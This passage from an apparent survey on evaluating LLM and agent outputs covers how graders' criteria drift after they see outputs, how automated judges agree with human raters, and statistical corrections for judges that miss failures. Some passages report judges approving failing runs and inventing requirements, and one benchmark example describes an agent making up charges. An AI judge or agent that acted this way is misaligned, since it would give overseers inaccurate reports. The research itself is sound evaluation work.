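In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people to write criteria before seeing any outputs, which the EvalGen study had not done. The participants were ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers) and ten lay users who had previously received help from a dietitian, tutor or teaching assistant. Each person worked through three scenarios in one field, with tasks such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a student a hint about an equation.

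For each scenario, people read the prompt and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three answers, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and refining or adding to their criteria. Five language models, including those three, followed the same two steps.

The experts wrote slightly more criteria in the second step, after seeing the answers, than in the first. The sum of the averages for each theme rose from 22.4 to 25.6 criteria per dietitian and from 14.4 to 17.4 per maths teacher. For lay users, it fell from 19.2 to 14.0 in nutrition and rose from 13.4 to 14.4 in maths. The criteria's content changed more than the totals, as some of the experts' averages show.

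| Experts' criteria, average per person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Dietitians: easy to understand** | 0 | 4.2 |
| **Dietitians: visual formatting** | 0 | 1.4 |
| **Dietitians: safety of the diet** | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| **Dietitians: follow-up questions** | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| **Dietitians: correct allergens** | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **Maths teachers: visual formatting** | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Maths teachers: hinting strategy** | 0.8 | 1.6 |
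| **Maths teachers: identifying errors** | 0.8 | 0 |

The second column counts only criteria that people added or refined after seeing the answers. Criteria they left alone stayed on the list, so the falling numbers don't mean that the dietitians stopped caring about allergens. People paid less attention to these themes in the second round of writing. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the concrete answers narrowed people's focus.

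The experts may have left presentation until later partly because of how the interviewers worded their questions. In the first step, the interviewers asked questions such as what specific type of information an answer should include, which invites criteria about content. The wording can't explain everything, because lay users heard the same questions and did write criteria about formatting at that stage.

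Some of the added criteria look like discoveries. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. This dietitian also had a criterion against specific diets such as ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the new criterion probably extended a principle they already held. Another dietitian wanted answers to call a cereal's added sugar "high" rather than "likely high" if it exceeded 20% of the recommended daily value.

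Other added criteria fit construction better. Two qualified maths teachers read the same explanations of quadratic equations. One added that an answer should not describe what the discriminant does, while the other wanted it to cover the discriminant's implications. The discriminant is the part of the quadratic formula that determines how many real solutions there are. Neither position is a mistake, and the teachers may have had different students in mind.

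There were also signs of accommodation, in the form of copying the answers' features rather than lowering the standard. After seeing an answer that opened by calling the cereal a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to give their verdict right away. Experts, lay users and models all added criteria for features that the answers already had, including headings, lists and worked examples. These features may still be important, since a dietitian might realise that patients need a clear layout only after seeing one.

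The models were the clearest case, because their criteria mostly described what the answers already contained. People often added criteria about what was wrong or missing, but the models did not. After reading an answer that identified a cereal's high sugar content, one model added that as a criterion. A dietitian had asked for the sugar content from the start. Another model's criteria included explaining how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian who had read the same answers wanted them to avoid the term. Szymanski and colleagues warn that taking criteria from outputs in this way can legitimise the outputs' errors. Their models date from 2024 and had only minimal instructions, so current models might do better.

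The researchers ask how much of what they saw was genuine criteria drift and how much was overfitting. A machine learning model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Criteria might similarly suit three particular answers and no others. The researchers also cite studies of belief updating, which suggest that people given the same information tend to shift their views in the same direction. That could explain why the different groups' criteria converged.

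Researchers could test for overfitting by comparing how well each expert's criteria from before and after seeing the answers predict the expert's overall grades on new answers from a different model. If the later criteria predict these grades better, the expert has probably learned something general, but if they do better only on the original three answers, they have overfitted. Szymanski and colleagues did not test either set of criteria on new answers. They also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes on its criteria without reading any answers, so some of the additions may have come from having more time to think.

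Even so, they propose a workflow that would guard against accommodation. Experts would write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the budget allows, return later to read outputs slowly for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute criteria about clarity and layout during ordinary usability tests. Models would draft basic checks from the prompt alone. Having experts write criteria first records what they wanted before the outputs could influence them, which makes later changes easier to examine. Nobody has yet tested the workflow. A team that skipped the experts' second step to save money would miss what experts discover by reading outputs.

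### Agreeing with the judge

People who write criteria for an automated judge also see its verdicts, which can influence the criteria. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 practitioners at IBM who used a tool of that name to refine criteria and compare the judge's verdicts with their own. Each completed six tasks, covering summaries, answers to staff questions and invitations to an office party. The judge scored each output against a rubric in three of the tasks and compared outputs in pairs in the other three.

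When people used rubrics, their most common change was to make a definition more specific (37% of changes). Another 18% of changes switched to a different judge model. These percentages come from a small number of revisions. The 131 evaluations covered 90 tasks, so only about 41 followed an earlier attempt at the same task.

When people made their criteria more specific, they often fitted them too closely to the example. For an article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*, one person required the summary to describe the dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date. This criterion may work well for summaries of that article, but summaries of any other article would all fail it. This is clearly the overfitting that Szymanski and colleagues worry about. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people a variety of articles and outputs while they write their criteria.

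The party invitations raised a different problem, because people disagreed about what inclusiveness meant. Some thought an inclusive email should mention Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others thought it should mention no particular culture. One took inclusiveness to mean keeping gifts within a $40 budget. More examples wouldn't necessarily have led them to agree. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators often skip systematization, the step of turning a broad concept such as fairness into an explicit account in measurable terms. A team that did this first could have chosen between mentioning every holiday and mentioning none before it read any invitations.

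Some of the practitioners changed their expected verdicts partway through to match the judge's, often because its explanations had convinced them. One reported that the judge was more accurate than they were on their own measure of faithfulness and had helped them find gaps in a quick assessment. That sounds like discovery. The judge may have flagged an unsupported claim that the person had missed, in which case the criterion stayed the same and the person applied it better.

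But people can also defer to a judge that is wrong. In 35% of the evaluations, the tool detected that the judge's result depended on the order of the options, and such a result is a poor reason for a person to change their mind. Agreement rises whether the judge moves towards the person or the person moves towards the judge, so higher agreement doesn't show that the criteria have improved. If graders record their verdicts before seeing the judge's, the record can be used to check who changed.

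### Merging criteria into a broad impression

Some criteria may appear to change because people never applied them separately. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. In the first round, they scored answers from 1 to 5 on named criteria such as correctness, depth and relevance. Two analysts then compared the scores with the academics' written explanations.

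The evaluators often used one criterion to express a view about another. They confused correctness with depth, bias and consistency, and relevance with five other criteria. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had reduced a detailed form to a few broad impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was. Long answers with many references made a good impression, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work.

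In the second round, the researchers removed the names of the criteria and asked only the corresponding questions, but the confusion continued. When the three evaluators scored the relevance of an answer about a travel schedule, one gave it the lowest score, one the middle score and one the highest. The first two made similar complaints about a missing timetable, and the third left no comment. In the third round, the researchers asked the evaluators to report errors with a yes or no, and used questions designed to mislead. One question was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the problem.

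According to the researchers, the evaluators became more willing over the rounds to accept speculative answers as good enough. This would be accommodation, but the study provides only weak evidence for it. The questions, the forms and the number of prompts all changed from round to round, and the companies may have updated their chatbots over the months of testing. The third round's trick questions also made errors harder to spot. To show that the evaluators had become more tolerant, the researchers would have had to have them re-evaluate some first-round answers using the original form.

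The evidence that criteria merged is stronger, because it doesn't depend on comparing rounds. It also complicates the evidence for reinterpretation. A grader who has been failing inaccurate answers and starts failing short ones for "correctness" may have redefined the word, or may only have been unhappy with the answers and chosen the closest available criterion.

### Whether criteria ever settle

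Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the developers' criteria, because the developers had adapted them to the behaviour of the model they were grading. If criteria depend on outputs, new outputs can always change them.

Shankar and colleagues find a parallel in the courts, where criteria are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving. One of their participants said that people "know a bad output when they see it", which reminded them of a 1964 obscenity case. In that case, Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote that he knew it when he saw it. The legal scholar Paul Gewirtz later defended this kind of judgement, arguing that a judge may give the best answer available at the time and keep thinking. Shankar and colleagues also question whether a true set of labels exists for an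 automated judge to match.

Stewart's remark is a poor illustration of criteria that never settle, because it describes a standard that someone can apply but can't put into words, and such a standard may be stable. A developer who can't explain what makes an answer bad might still fail the same answers every month. Legal precedent is a more relevant example, but it supports a weaker claim. Courts usually decide similar cases the way earlier courts did, while new kinds of cases raise new questions. Similarly, a list of criteria might never be complete even if most of the criteria already on it had settled.

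Researchers have also used teaching as a comparison, but to support opposite advice. Shankar and colleagues cite work on Gradescope, a system for marking handwritten assignments, which observed that teachers often update their rubrics to reflect common errors as they mark. Szymanski and colleagues cite long-standing recommendations that teachers write rubrics before they see any students' work, so that the work doesn't influence the standard. A teacher can reasonably do both. Suppose a third of the class drops a minus sign. If the teacher adds a rule to deduct one mark for this, the rubric becomes more precise and the correct answer stays the same. If the teacher stops deducting marks because so many students made the mistake, the teacher has lowered the standard to fit the class. A teacher also eventually finishes marking and can go back to the first papers, whereas an agent in use keeps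 producing new transcripts.

The EvalGen sessions show that criteria can change during grading, and the proper noun cases suggest that outputs can influence them, but neither shows that criteria would keep changing indefinitely. Graders would have to keep seeing something new in the outputs, and a model that doesn't change may eventually run out of new ways to fail at a narrow task. Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to the model or prompt can set off criteria drift, so criteria might settle for a while and start changing again when the developers switch models.

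The labelling experiment described by Amershi lasted longer but had only two sessions. People's labels had shifted after four weeks. The experiment could not show whether a third set would have matched the second.

To answer the question, a study would have to follow graders for months. They would write their criteria before seeing any outputs, then grade a new batch from an unchanged model each week. Every batch would include some old outputs, not marked as repeats, to measure how often graders contradict themselves. A comparison group would spend the same time refining criteria without seeing outputs. Halfway through, some graders would switch to a different model.

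If criteria settle, people should add fewer of them each week, and their grades on the repeated outputs should eventually vary no more than ordinary inconsistency would explain. A new model might then cause a burst of changes that also dies down. If Shankar and colleagues are right, people should keep reinterpreting their criteria even after months with the same model. The graders who switched would also help identify accommodation. If a developer had come to accept a few common nouns but began failing them again once a better model rarely produced any, the lenient rule was probably an allowance for the old model.

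## How closely judges match people on written criteria

Good automated judges now agree with a person on roughly nine in ten written criteria, about as often as two people agree with each other. One disagreement in ten can still change the results of a lot of runs, because many agent tests count a run as a success only if it meets every criterion.

### When every criterion has to pass

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced OS-RecoveryEval, a benchmark that tests whether agents operating a desktop computer can recover from mistakes. The agent takes over a half-finished task that already contains a mistake. In one task, the agent has already skipped seven real payment profiles and made up charges instead, and the false figures now appear in a saved memo and a draft post. The agent succeeds only if its run meets every criterion in the task's rubric.

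The judge is OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Terra, which reads the transcript and screenshots and decides one criterion at a time. It is instructed to ignore every requirement outside that criterion and not to count a claim that appears only in the agent's final message. The human annotators, graduate students in AI, worked from the same rules. On a random sample of 245 runs, the judge and the annotators each made 4,390 decisions, about 18 per run, and agreed on 90.5% of them.

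Both passed 29 runs, so they would report the same 11.8% success rate for the agents, but only 22 of those runs were the same.

| | Judge: fail | Judge: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: fail** | 209 | 7 | 216 |
| **People: pass** | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| **Total** | 216 | 29 | 245 |

On whole runs, raw agreement between the judge and people is 94%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.73. The judge's failure recall is 97%, but its false failure rate is 24%. The errors cancel out in the average success rate, but the judge is less reliable for identifying which runs succeeded, because people rejected about a quarter of the runs it passed.

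If a judge gives the right verdict on each criterion with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes a run that meets all n criteria with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.905 and n = 18, that is 17%, so the judge would have passed about five of the 29 runs that people passed. In fact it passed 22, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.5% per criterion on those runs. Most of the roughly 417 disputed decisions were therefore probably in runs that failed another criterion anyway, where one more error would not change the overall verdict.

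A judge passes a bad run only if it misses every criterion the run breaks. That takes five misses if the run breaks five criteria, but only one if it breaks a single criterion. As agents improve and more of their failures come down to one criterion, a judge will let more of the bad runs through, even if it is just as accurate on each criterion as before.

Hu and colleagues also measured how well two people agreed on whole runs, using a different set of runs from three of the six agents. Kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, so the judge is probably a little less reliable than a second person. The judge was also slightly generous, scoring runs about two points higher than people did. Claude Opus 5, a model from another company, was about equally generous on the same sample.

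### What the judge gets to see

The form in which a judge receives a run can matter as much as the choice of model. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, all containing linked data about one fictional user. An agent might have to work out the user's most common route and order a ride along it. Four people split the grading of 128 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, judging 1,094 criteria in total.

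The researchers compared two ways of using the same judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. One judge received the whole run. The other received each step separately, and a criterion counted as met if any step appeared to meet it.

| | Whole run at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on the whole task** | 89% (kappa 0.77) | 80% (kappa 0.61) |
| **Agreement on single criteria** | 86% (kappa 0.69) | 81% (kappa 0.51) |
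| **Criteria the judge passed and people failed** | 79 | 188 |

The judge that saw the whole run wrongly failed 69 criteria and wrongly passed 79. The step-by-step judge was far too lenient, partly because it has a new chance to pass a criterion by mistake at every step, and no later step can cancel the pass. If the chance of a mistaken pass were only 1% per step, a run of 34 steps would produce one 29% of the time. An agent could also enter the right date in a form, change it to the wrong one, and keep the credit.

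How often the judge erred also depended on the kind of criterion. It made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but it disagreed with people on 15% of the criteria about whether the agent had reported the right answer. Jang and colleagues note that the latter also leave people more room for interpretation.

Using a larger model as the judge did not improve agreement with people. The full GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa of the six models tested, 0.51, because it failed 27 of the runs that people had passed, more than half of them. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, 0.79. Agreement also varied with the agent being judged. The original judge's kappa fell to 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and was 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. These samples are small, but they suggest that agreement measured on one agent's runs may not hold for another's.

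Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that a judge's inputs had a similar effect when agents used Android phones. Their judges decided only whether the agent had completed the task, and the researchers compared these decisions with human labels for 931 runs. GPT-5-mini was right 83.8% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot, and 90.8% of the time when it saw 48 screenshots spread over the run. With that model, this simple method did at least as well as four more elaborate ones from existing benchmarks and another from a test of web agents.

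### Overlooked requirements and invented ones

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues compared 18 judge models on 2,458 criteria. About two thirds of the criteria concerned research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and the rest concerned coding-agent transcripts, averaging 49,400 tokens. A hired group and an internal group labelled the items independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then rechecked each disagreement to settle the label.

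Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that it passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that passed every criterion would score 50%, but its raw accuracy on the coding criteria would be 83%, because the agents had met 698 of the 843.

| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| **Best judge** | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
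| **Hired annotators** | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| **Internal annotators** | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| **Weakest judge (Llama 3.1 8B)** | 51.6% | 61.7% |

In both fields, the best judge falls between the two groups of people. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because any mistake that both groups made became the official label.

When strong judges were wrong, they had mostly either accepted partial evidence or added a requirement of their own. One criterion listed the fields that a table row had to contain, including a study's title and its F-test, a statistical result. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B overlooked the missing fields and passed the row because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described filters for code matching public sources because the answer did not explicitly call the filters a necessary measure, although the criterion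 did not require this.

A judge can also replace a criterion with a rule that seems more sensible. One coding agent was required to write to the user in Chinese but wrote in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user had written in English. Many people would prefer the judge's rule, but developers who relied on the verdict would wrongly believe that their agent had followed the instruction to write in Chinese.

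Judges did much worse on coding transcripts when they checked several criteria in one call. With four or five at once, every model tested lost accuracy. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five, although this comparison used only a fifth of the items. On research reports, the changes were mostly small. The judge in *iOSWorld* received a task's whole rubric at once, more than eight criteria on average, while the one in OS-RecoveryEval received a single criterion. This may partly explain why agreement on criteria was lower in *iOSWorld*.

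The scores in the table apply to unusually clear criteria. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" has no definite answer unless someone sets a date. They also removed criteria that depended on subjective preference or combined several independent conditions. A team's own rubric is likely to contain some criteria of all these kinds.

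An earlier test, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues' *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (2025), supplied some of those criteria and shows how judges did before the criteria were filtered. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and nine of them graded 303 reports by three research agents. The judges were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. It was 0.72 to 0.76 when the choice was pass or fail, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also choose "partially satisfied". Better judges alone can't explain the higher scores in the later test, because it also had clearer criteria, labels that had been checked a second time and a different measure of agreement.

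Implicit criteria, which are in the rubric but not in the user's question, accounted for the largest number of mismatches between judges and experts. For instance, an explanation of a medical treatment should cover side effects even if nobody asks. The number was high mainly because the rubrics contained so many implicit criteria. Judges and experts disagreed at a slightly higher rate about references and about whether a report drew its sources together. They disagreed less about mandatory criteria than about optional ones.

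Small changes in the criteria's wording affected the results more than which of these three judges was used. Adding a few brief examples to each criterion raised macro F1 by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, in one case from 0.76 to 0.56. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting probably changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If so, the judge may have applied the new text faithfully while the experts were still using the original.

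### Errors that voting leaves in place

A common remedy for unreliable verdicts is to run the judge several times and take the majority. If each run gives the right verdict on a criterion with probability p, the majority of three independent runs is right with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

Taking the majority of three independent votes raises accuracy from 80% to 90% when a judge is right 80% of the time, but lowers it from 30% to 22% when the judge is right only 30% of the time. In tests by Peng and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right more often than not on about 80% of the coding criteria, and voting made those verdicts nearly perfect. On the other 20%, the majority of nine votes was wrong every time. Most of the models improved with three to five votes and gained little from more.

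Many errors also remain when the judging method changes but the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues looked for phone runs that at least four of the five borrowed judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the model, they found 48 such runs, 30 of which were successes that the judges had rejected. The most common cause was that the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they found 78, of which 71 were failures that the judges had accepted. Often the agent had done only part of the task or had ignored a condition, such as that the car park had to be the nearest one.

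Only 22 of 104 runs were on both lists. Different models seem to make different mistakes, and the results on coding and research criteria support this. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, three of the strongest judges, the average overlap in errors was 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. A second opinion is therefore probably more useful from a different model than from the same one.

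Anyone who combines judges still has to decide which errors to tolerate. Wang and colleagues counted the votes of six judging methods, all using GPT-5-mini. When a run needed three votes to pass, 90% of the runs that passed were truly successful, and the judges rejected 7% of the successful runs. Requiring five votes raised the share of passing runs that were successful to 95%, but the judges then rejected a third of the successful runs.

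### Judges that approved known failures

The strongest evidence against automated judges comes from medicine. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had two language models diagnose 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively less information. Two licensed physicians and two senior clinical interns scored the answers on seven criteria, including the accuracy of the diagnosis and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers then gave four automated judges 142 answers with human scores of 0.25 or less out of 1. Each judge received the case, the full answer, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. The table shows how often the judges still gave these answers 0.75 or more.

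| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 142 | 47.9% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B** | 141 | 56.7% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 142 | 88.7% |
| **HuatuoGPT-o1-8B** | 138 | 100% |

In one case, an infant had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. The model's reasoning contained signs of this condition, but its final answer named a blockage in the duodenum, the next part of the gut. The human experts gave the diagnosis 0, and the automated judges gave it full marks. Ajmal M. and colleagues argue that fluent, well-organised reasoning misled the judges, which would explain why they made this mistake despite having the correct diagnosis.

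These four judges were weak even for their time. GPT-4o-mini was the small version of OpenAI's 2024 model, and the other three have only eight billion parameters each. One of those three, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the weakest judge in the test by Peng and colleagues. It did barely better than chance on research reports, while the best judge reached 94.7%. The answers being evaluated came from GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT, a model trained for medicine, so each of these two judges was partly judging its own work.

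The sample contains only failures, so it can't show whether a judge approved good answers more often than bad ones, and nobody can calculate kappa from it. The researchers drew the low scores from all seven points of the rubric, so some of the 142 may be failures of explanation rather than diagnosis. But the result shows that a judge with a rubric and the right answer can still approve most of the failures it is given. A team using a small or old model as a judge can't assume that it will agree with people as closely as frontier models do.

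### Criteria with more than one reasonable verdict

All these comparisons treat the human label as the right answer. For some criteria, though, the same person may find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. Unlike criteria drift, it doesn't involve anyone changing their mind.

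Most studies make raters choose a single verdict, which hides whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Thirty are sure it is, 40 are sure it isn't, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If everyone in the undecided group answers "not toxic", the result is 30 to 70. The result would be the same for a second comment if 30 people were sure it was toxic and 70 were sure it wasn't. But 60 people consider "toxic" a reasonable label for the first comment, and only 30 do for the second. A website that removed anything most readers could reasonably call toxic would remove only the first comment.

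Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, raters' underlying views can be recovered from their single answers only if the form has an option for every combination of views. For the comments, a "maybe" option would meet this condition, as long as raters were told to choose it whenever both answers were reasonable. Another solution is to let raters mark every answer they find reasonable.

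The way people give their ratings can also change which judge looks best. If people answer "not toxic" when in doubt, a judge that answers "toxic" when in doubt gets a low score, even if it finds the same comments ambiguous. A judge that interprets the comments less accurately but also answers "not toxic" when in doubt may score higher. The researchers compared eight models on 11 rating tasks. For toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small came seventh when raters had to pick one answer. When the ratings included every reasonable answer, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse at matching people's decisions. The models are now old, so the ranking itself has little value, but the way ratings are collected could change the ranking of any set of judges.

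Part of the remaining gap between judges and people on written criteria may therefore not be error. Removing ambiguous criteria, as Peng and colleagues did, makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the cases where this matters most. Wang and colleagues had annotators discuss their disagreements and settle on one label. Before discussion, two annotators agreed on only 88.4% of phone runs, and the final labels don't show which runs they had found difficult.

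### Judging without a rubric

People's verdicts tend to be more consistent when they judge one criterion at a time. In *iOSWorld*, kappa between the judge and each of the four annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 for whole tasks, and over a narrower range, 0.67 to 0.72, for single criteria. The annotator with the lowest kappa for whole tasks had the highest for single criteria. Jang and colleagues suggest that the disagreements over whole tasks were about runs that met most but not all of their criteria.

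Judges do much worse when they have no written criteria and the question is difficult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

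The missing rubric can't explain the whole gap between 60% and the figures of around 90% for written criteria. Predicting which research will be valuable is harder than checking whether an agent booked a table, and even the human figure is well below 90%. But turning an expert's judgement into criteria a model can check is a large part of the work, and someone has done it before a test like OS-RecoveryEval begins.

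Those tests show that a strong judge can apply clear criteria about as reliably as a trained person, if it sees enough of the run. They can't show whether the criteria cover everything that matters. In OS-RecoveryEval, the judge and the annotators both had to ignore anything outside the criterion they were scoring. Under the same rules, both would pass the kitchenware shop's toaster run.

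## Why high agreement can coexist with missed failures

Four steps must succeed before an agent's failure lowers a reported score, and the usual comparison between an automated judge and human raters tests only one of them.

### Four steps from a failure to a score

The situation that exposes the failure must occur in the test, and a criterion must name the failure. The judge must then recognise it in the material it receives, and the verdict must count in the score. The share of failures that survive all four steps is a product of conditional probabilities:

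Failure recall = P(occurs) × P(named | occurs) × P(recognised | occurs, named) × P(counted | occurs, named, recognised)

Here "all failures" means every failure that customers would encounter. If a team counts only the failures in transcripts it has already collected, the first factor is 1.

The first step depends on the test cases. The kitchenware shop's agent overcharges only when a customer removes something from the basket, so a test in which no customer does this can't reveal the fault. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 12 versions of a retail agent on simulated customers. The average success score fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when customers who varied in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness replaced the benchmark's default customer.

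The toaster error is lost at the second step, because no criterion names it.

The third step depends on the judge model and the information it receives. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

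That experiment also shows why raw recall can make a judge look better than it is. The product above counts only failures that the judge recognises, so anyone estimating the third factor should also check how often the judge flags comparable runs without failures.

At the fourth step, even a correct verdict can have little or no effect on the result. If the shop had 20 criteria, including one about charges, and reported the average share passed, a run that overcharged the customer but met every other criterion would score 95%. The food-ordering system in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) didn't use the judge's quality scores to decide whether a run passed.

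Validation on labelled criteria measures only the third factor. The annotators and the judge receive the same transcripts and criteria, so the first two steps have already succeeded, and the comparison ends before anyone calculates a score. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of whether agents meet requirements that users leave unstated, is typical. It reports high agreement between its judge and people who used the same rubric, and concludes that the judge "reliably applies the rubric", which is the most that such a comparison can show.

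### A thousand transcripts

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain a failure. In 60 of those 100, the agent gives a wrong delivery date, a failure the rubric lists. In the other 40, it charges for something the customer removed, which the rubric doesn't list. No transcript contains both failures.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named failure** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
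| **Unnamed failure** | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Sound** | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| **Total** | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |

To validate the judge, people label every transcript on the named criterion. They mark 60 as failing and 940 as passing. The passing transcripts include those of the 40 overcharged customers, because their delivery dates were correct. The judge agrees with the labels on 54 failures and 922 passes, or 97.6% of transcripts, and finds 90% of the labeled failures.

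It catches 54 of the 100 bad transcripts, so its failure recall is only 54%. In terms of the four steps, recall is 1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 1. The first and last factors are 1 because the failures are already in the transcripts and every flag counts in the score.

Even a judge that recognised every wrong delivery date would raise failure recall only from 54% to 60%. Adding a criterion about charges would raise recall to 90% with the same judge, if it applied that criterion as well as it applies the one about dates. Developers who rely on the validation figures are more likely to choose the smaller improvement, because those figures count the six wrong dates that the judge missed as errors but don't count the 40 overcharges.

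### Correcting the reported failure rate

The judge flags 7.2% of transcripts, but some flags are false alarms and some failures go unflagged. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses four quantities:

- p is the apparent rate, the share of transcripts that the judge flags.
- Se is sensitivity, the share of true failures that it flags.
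- Sp is specificity, the share of sound transcripts that it passes.
- π is the true failure rate.

The judge's flags come from failures it catches and sound transcripts it wrongly fails:

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Measured against people's labels on the named criterion, the judge has a sensitivity of 54/60, or 0.900, and a specificity of 922/940, or about 0.981. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is then (0.072 + 0.981 − 1) / (0.900 + 0.981 − 1), or 6%. The correction removes the 18 false alarms and adds back the six misses.

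The corrected rate is accurate for wrong delivery dates, but it is well below the 10% of transcripts that contain a failure, because the labels used to measure the judge's errors count all 40 overcharges as passes. In this example, the correction moves the reported rate further from the rate customers experience.

The formula also breaks down when a judge with poor recall flags nothing in a batch. Then p is 0 and the numerator is Sp − 1, which can't be positive, so the estimate is zero or negative however many failures there are. If the judge never flags anything, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when the automatic check on their ordering agent failed no runs in a batch where human review had confirmed defects.

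Even a judge that catches some failures can flag nothing in a small sample. Suppose a judge catches 20% of failures and raises no false alarms. If 15% of transcripts are bad, it flags 3% of all transcripts on average and has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a batch of 100. The formula would then give a failure rate of 0%. If the developers know that the judge's recall is 20%, they can still put an upper limit of about 15% on the true rate. They can't set a limit if nobody has measured the recall.

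### What newer methods guarantee

Statisticians have recently adapted several methods to noisy judges. These methods combine many transcripts scored only by the judge with a small calibration set that people have also labelled.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's failure rate on the large set without using sensitivity or specificity. It subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and people's labels on the calibration set. In the example, the judge flagged 7.2% of transcripts and people marked 6% as failing the criterion, so the method would subtract 1.2 percentage points from the judge's rate on new transcripts. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

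Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the 414 to 494 votes in each comparison for calibration. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which makes them almost useless, and 27 to 30 points with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference.

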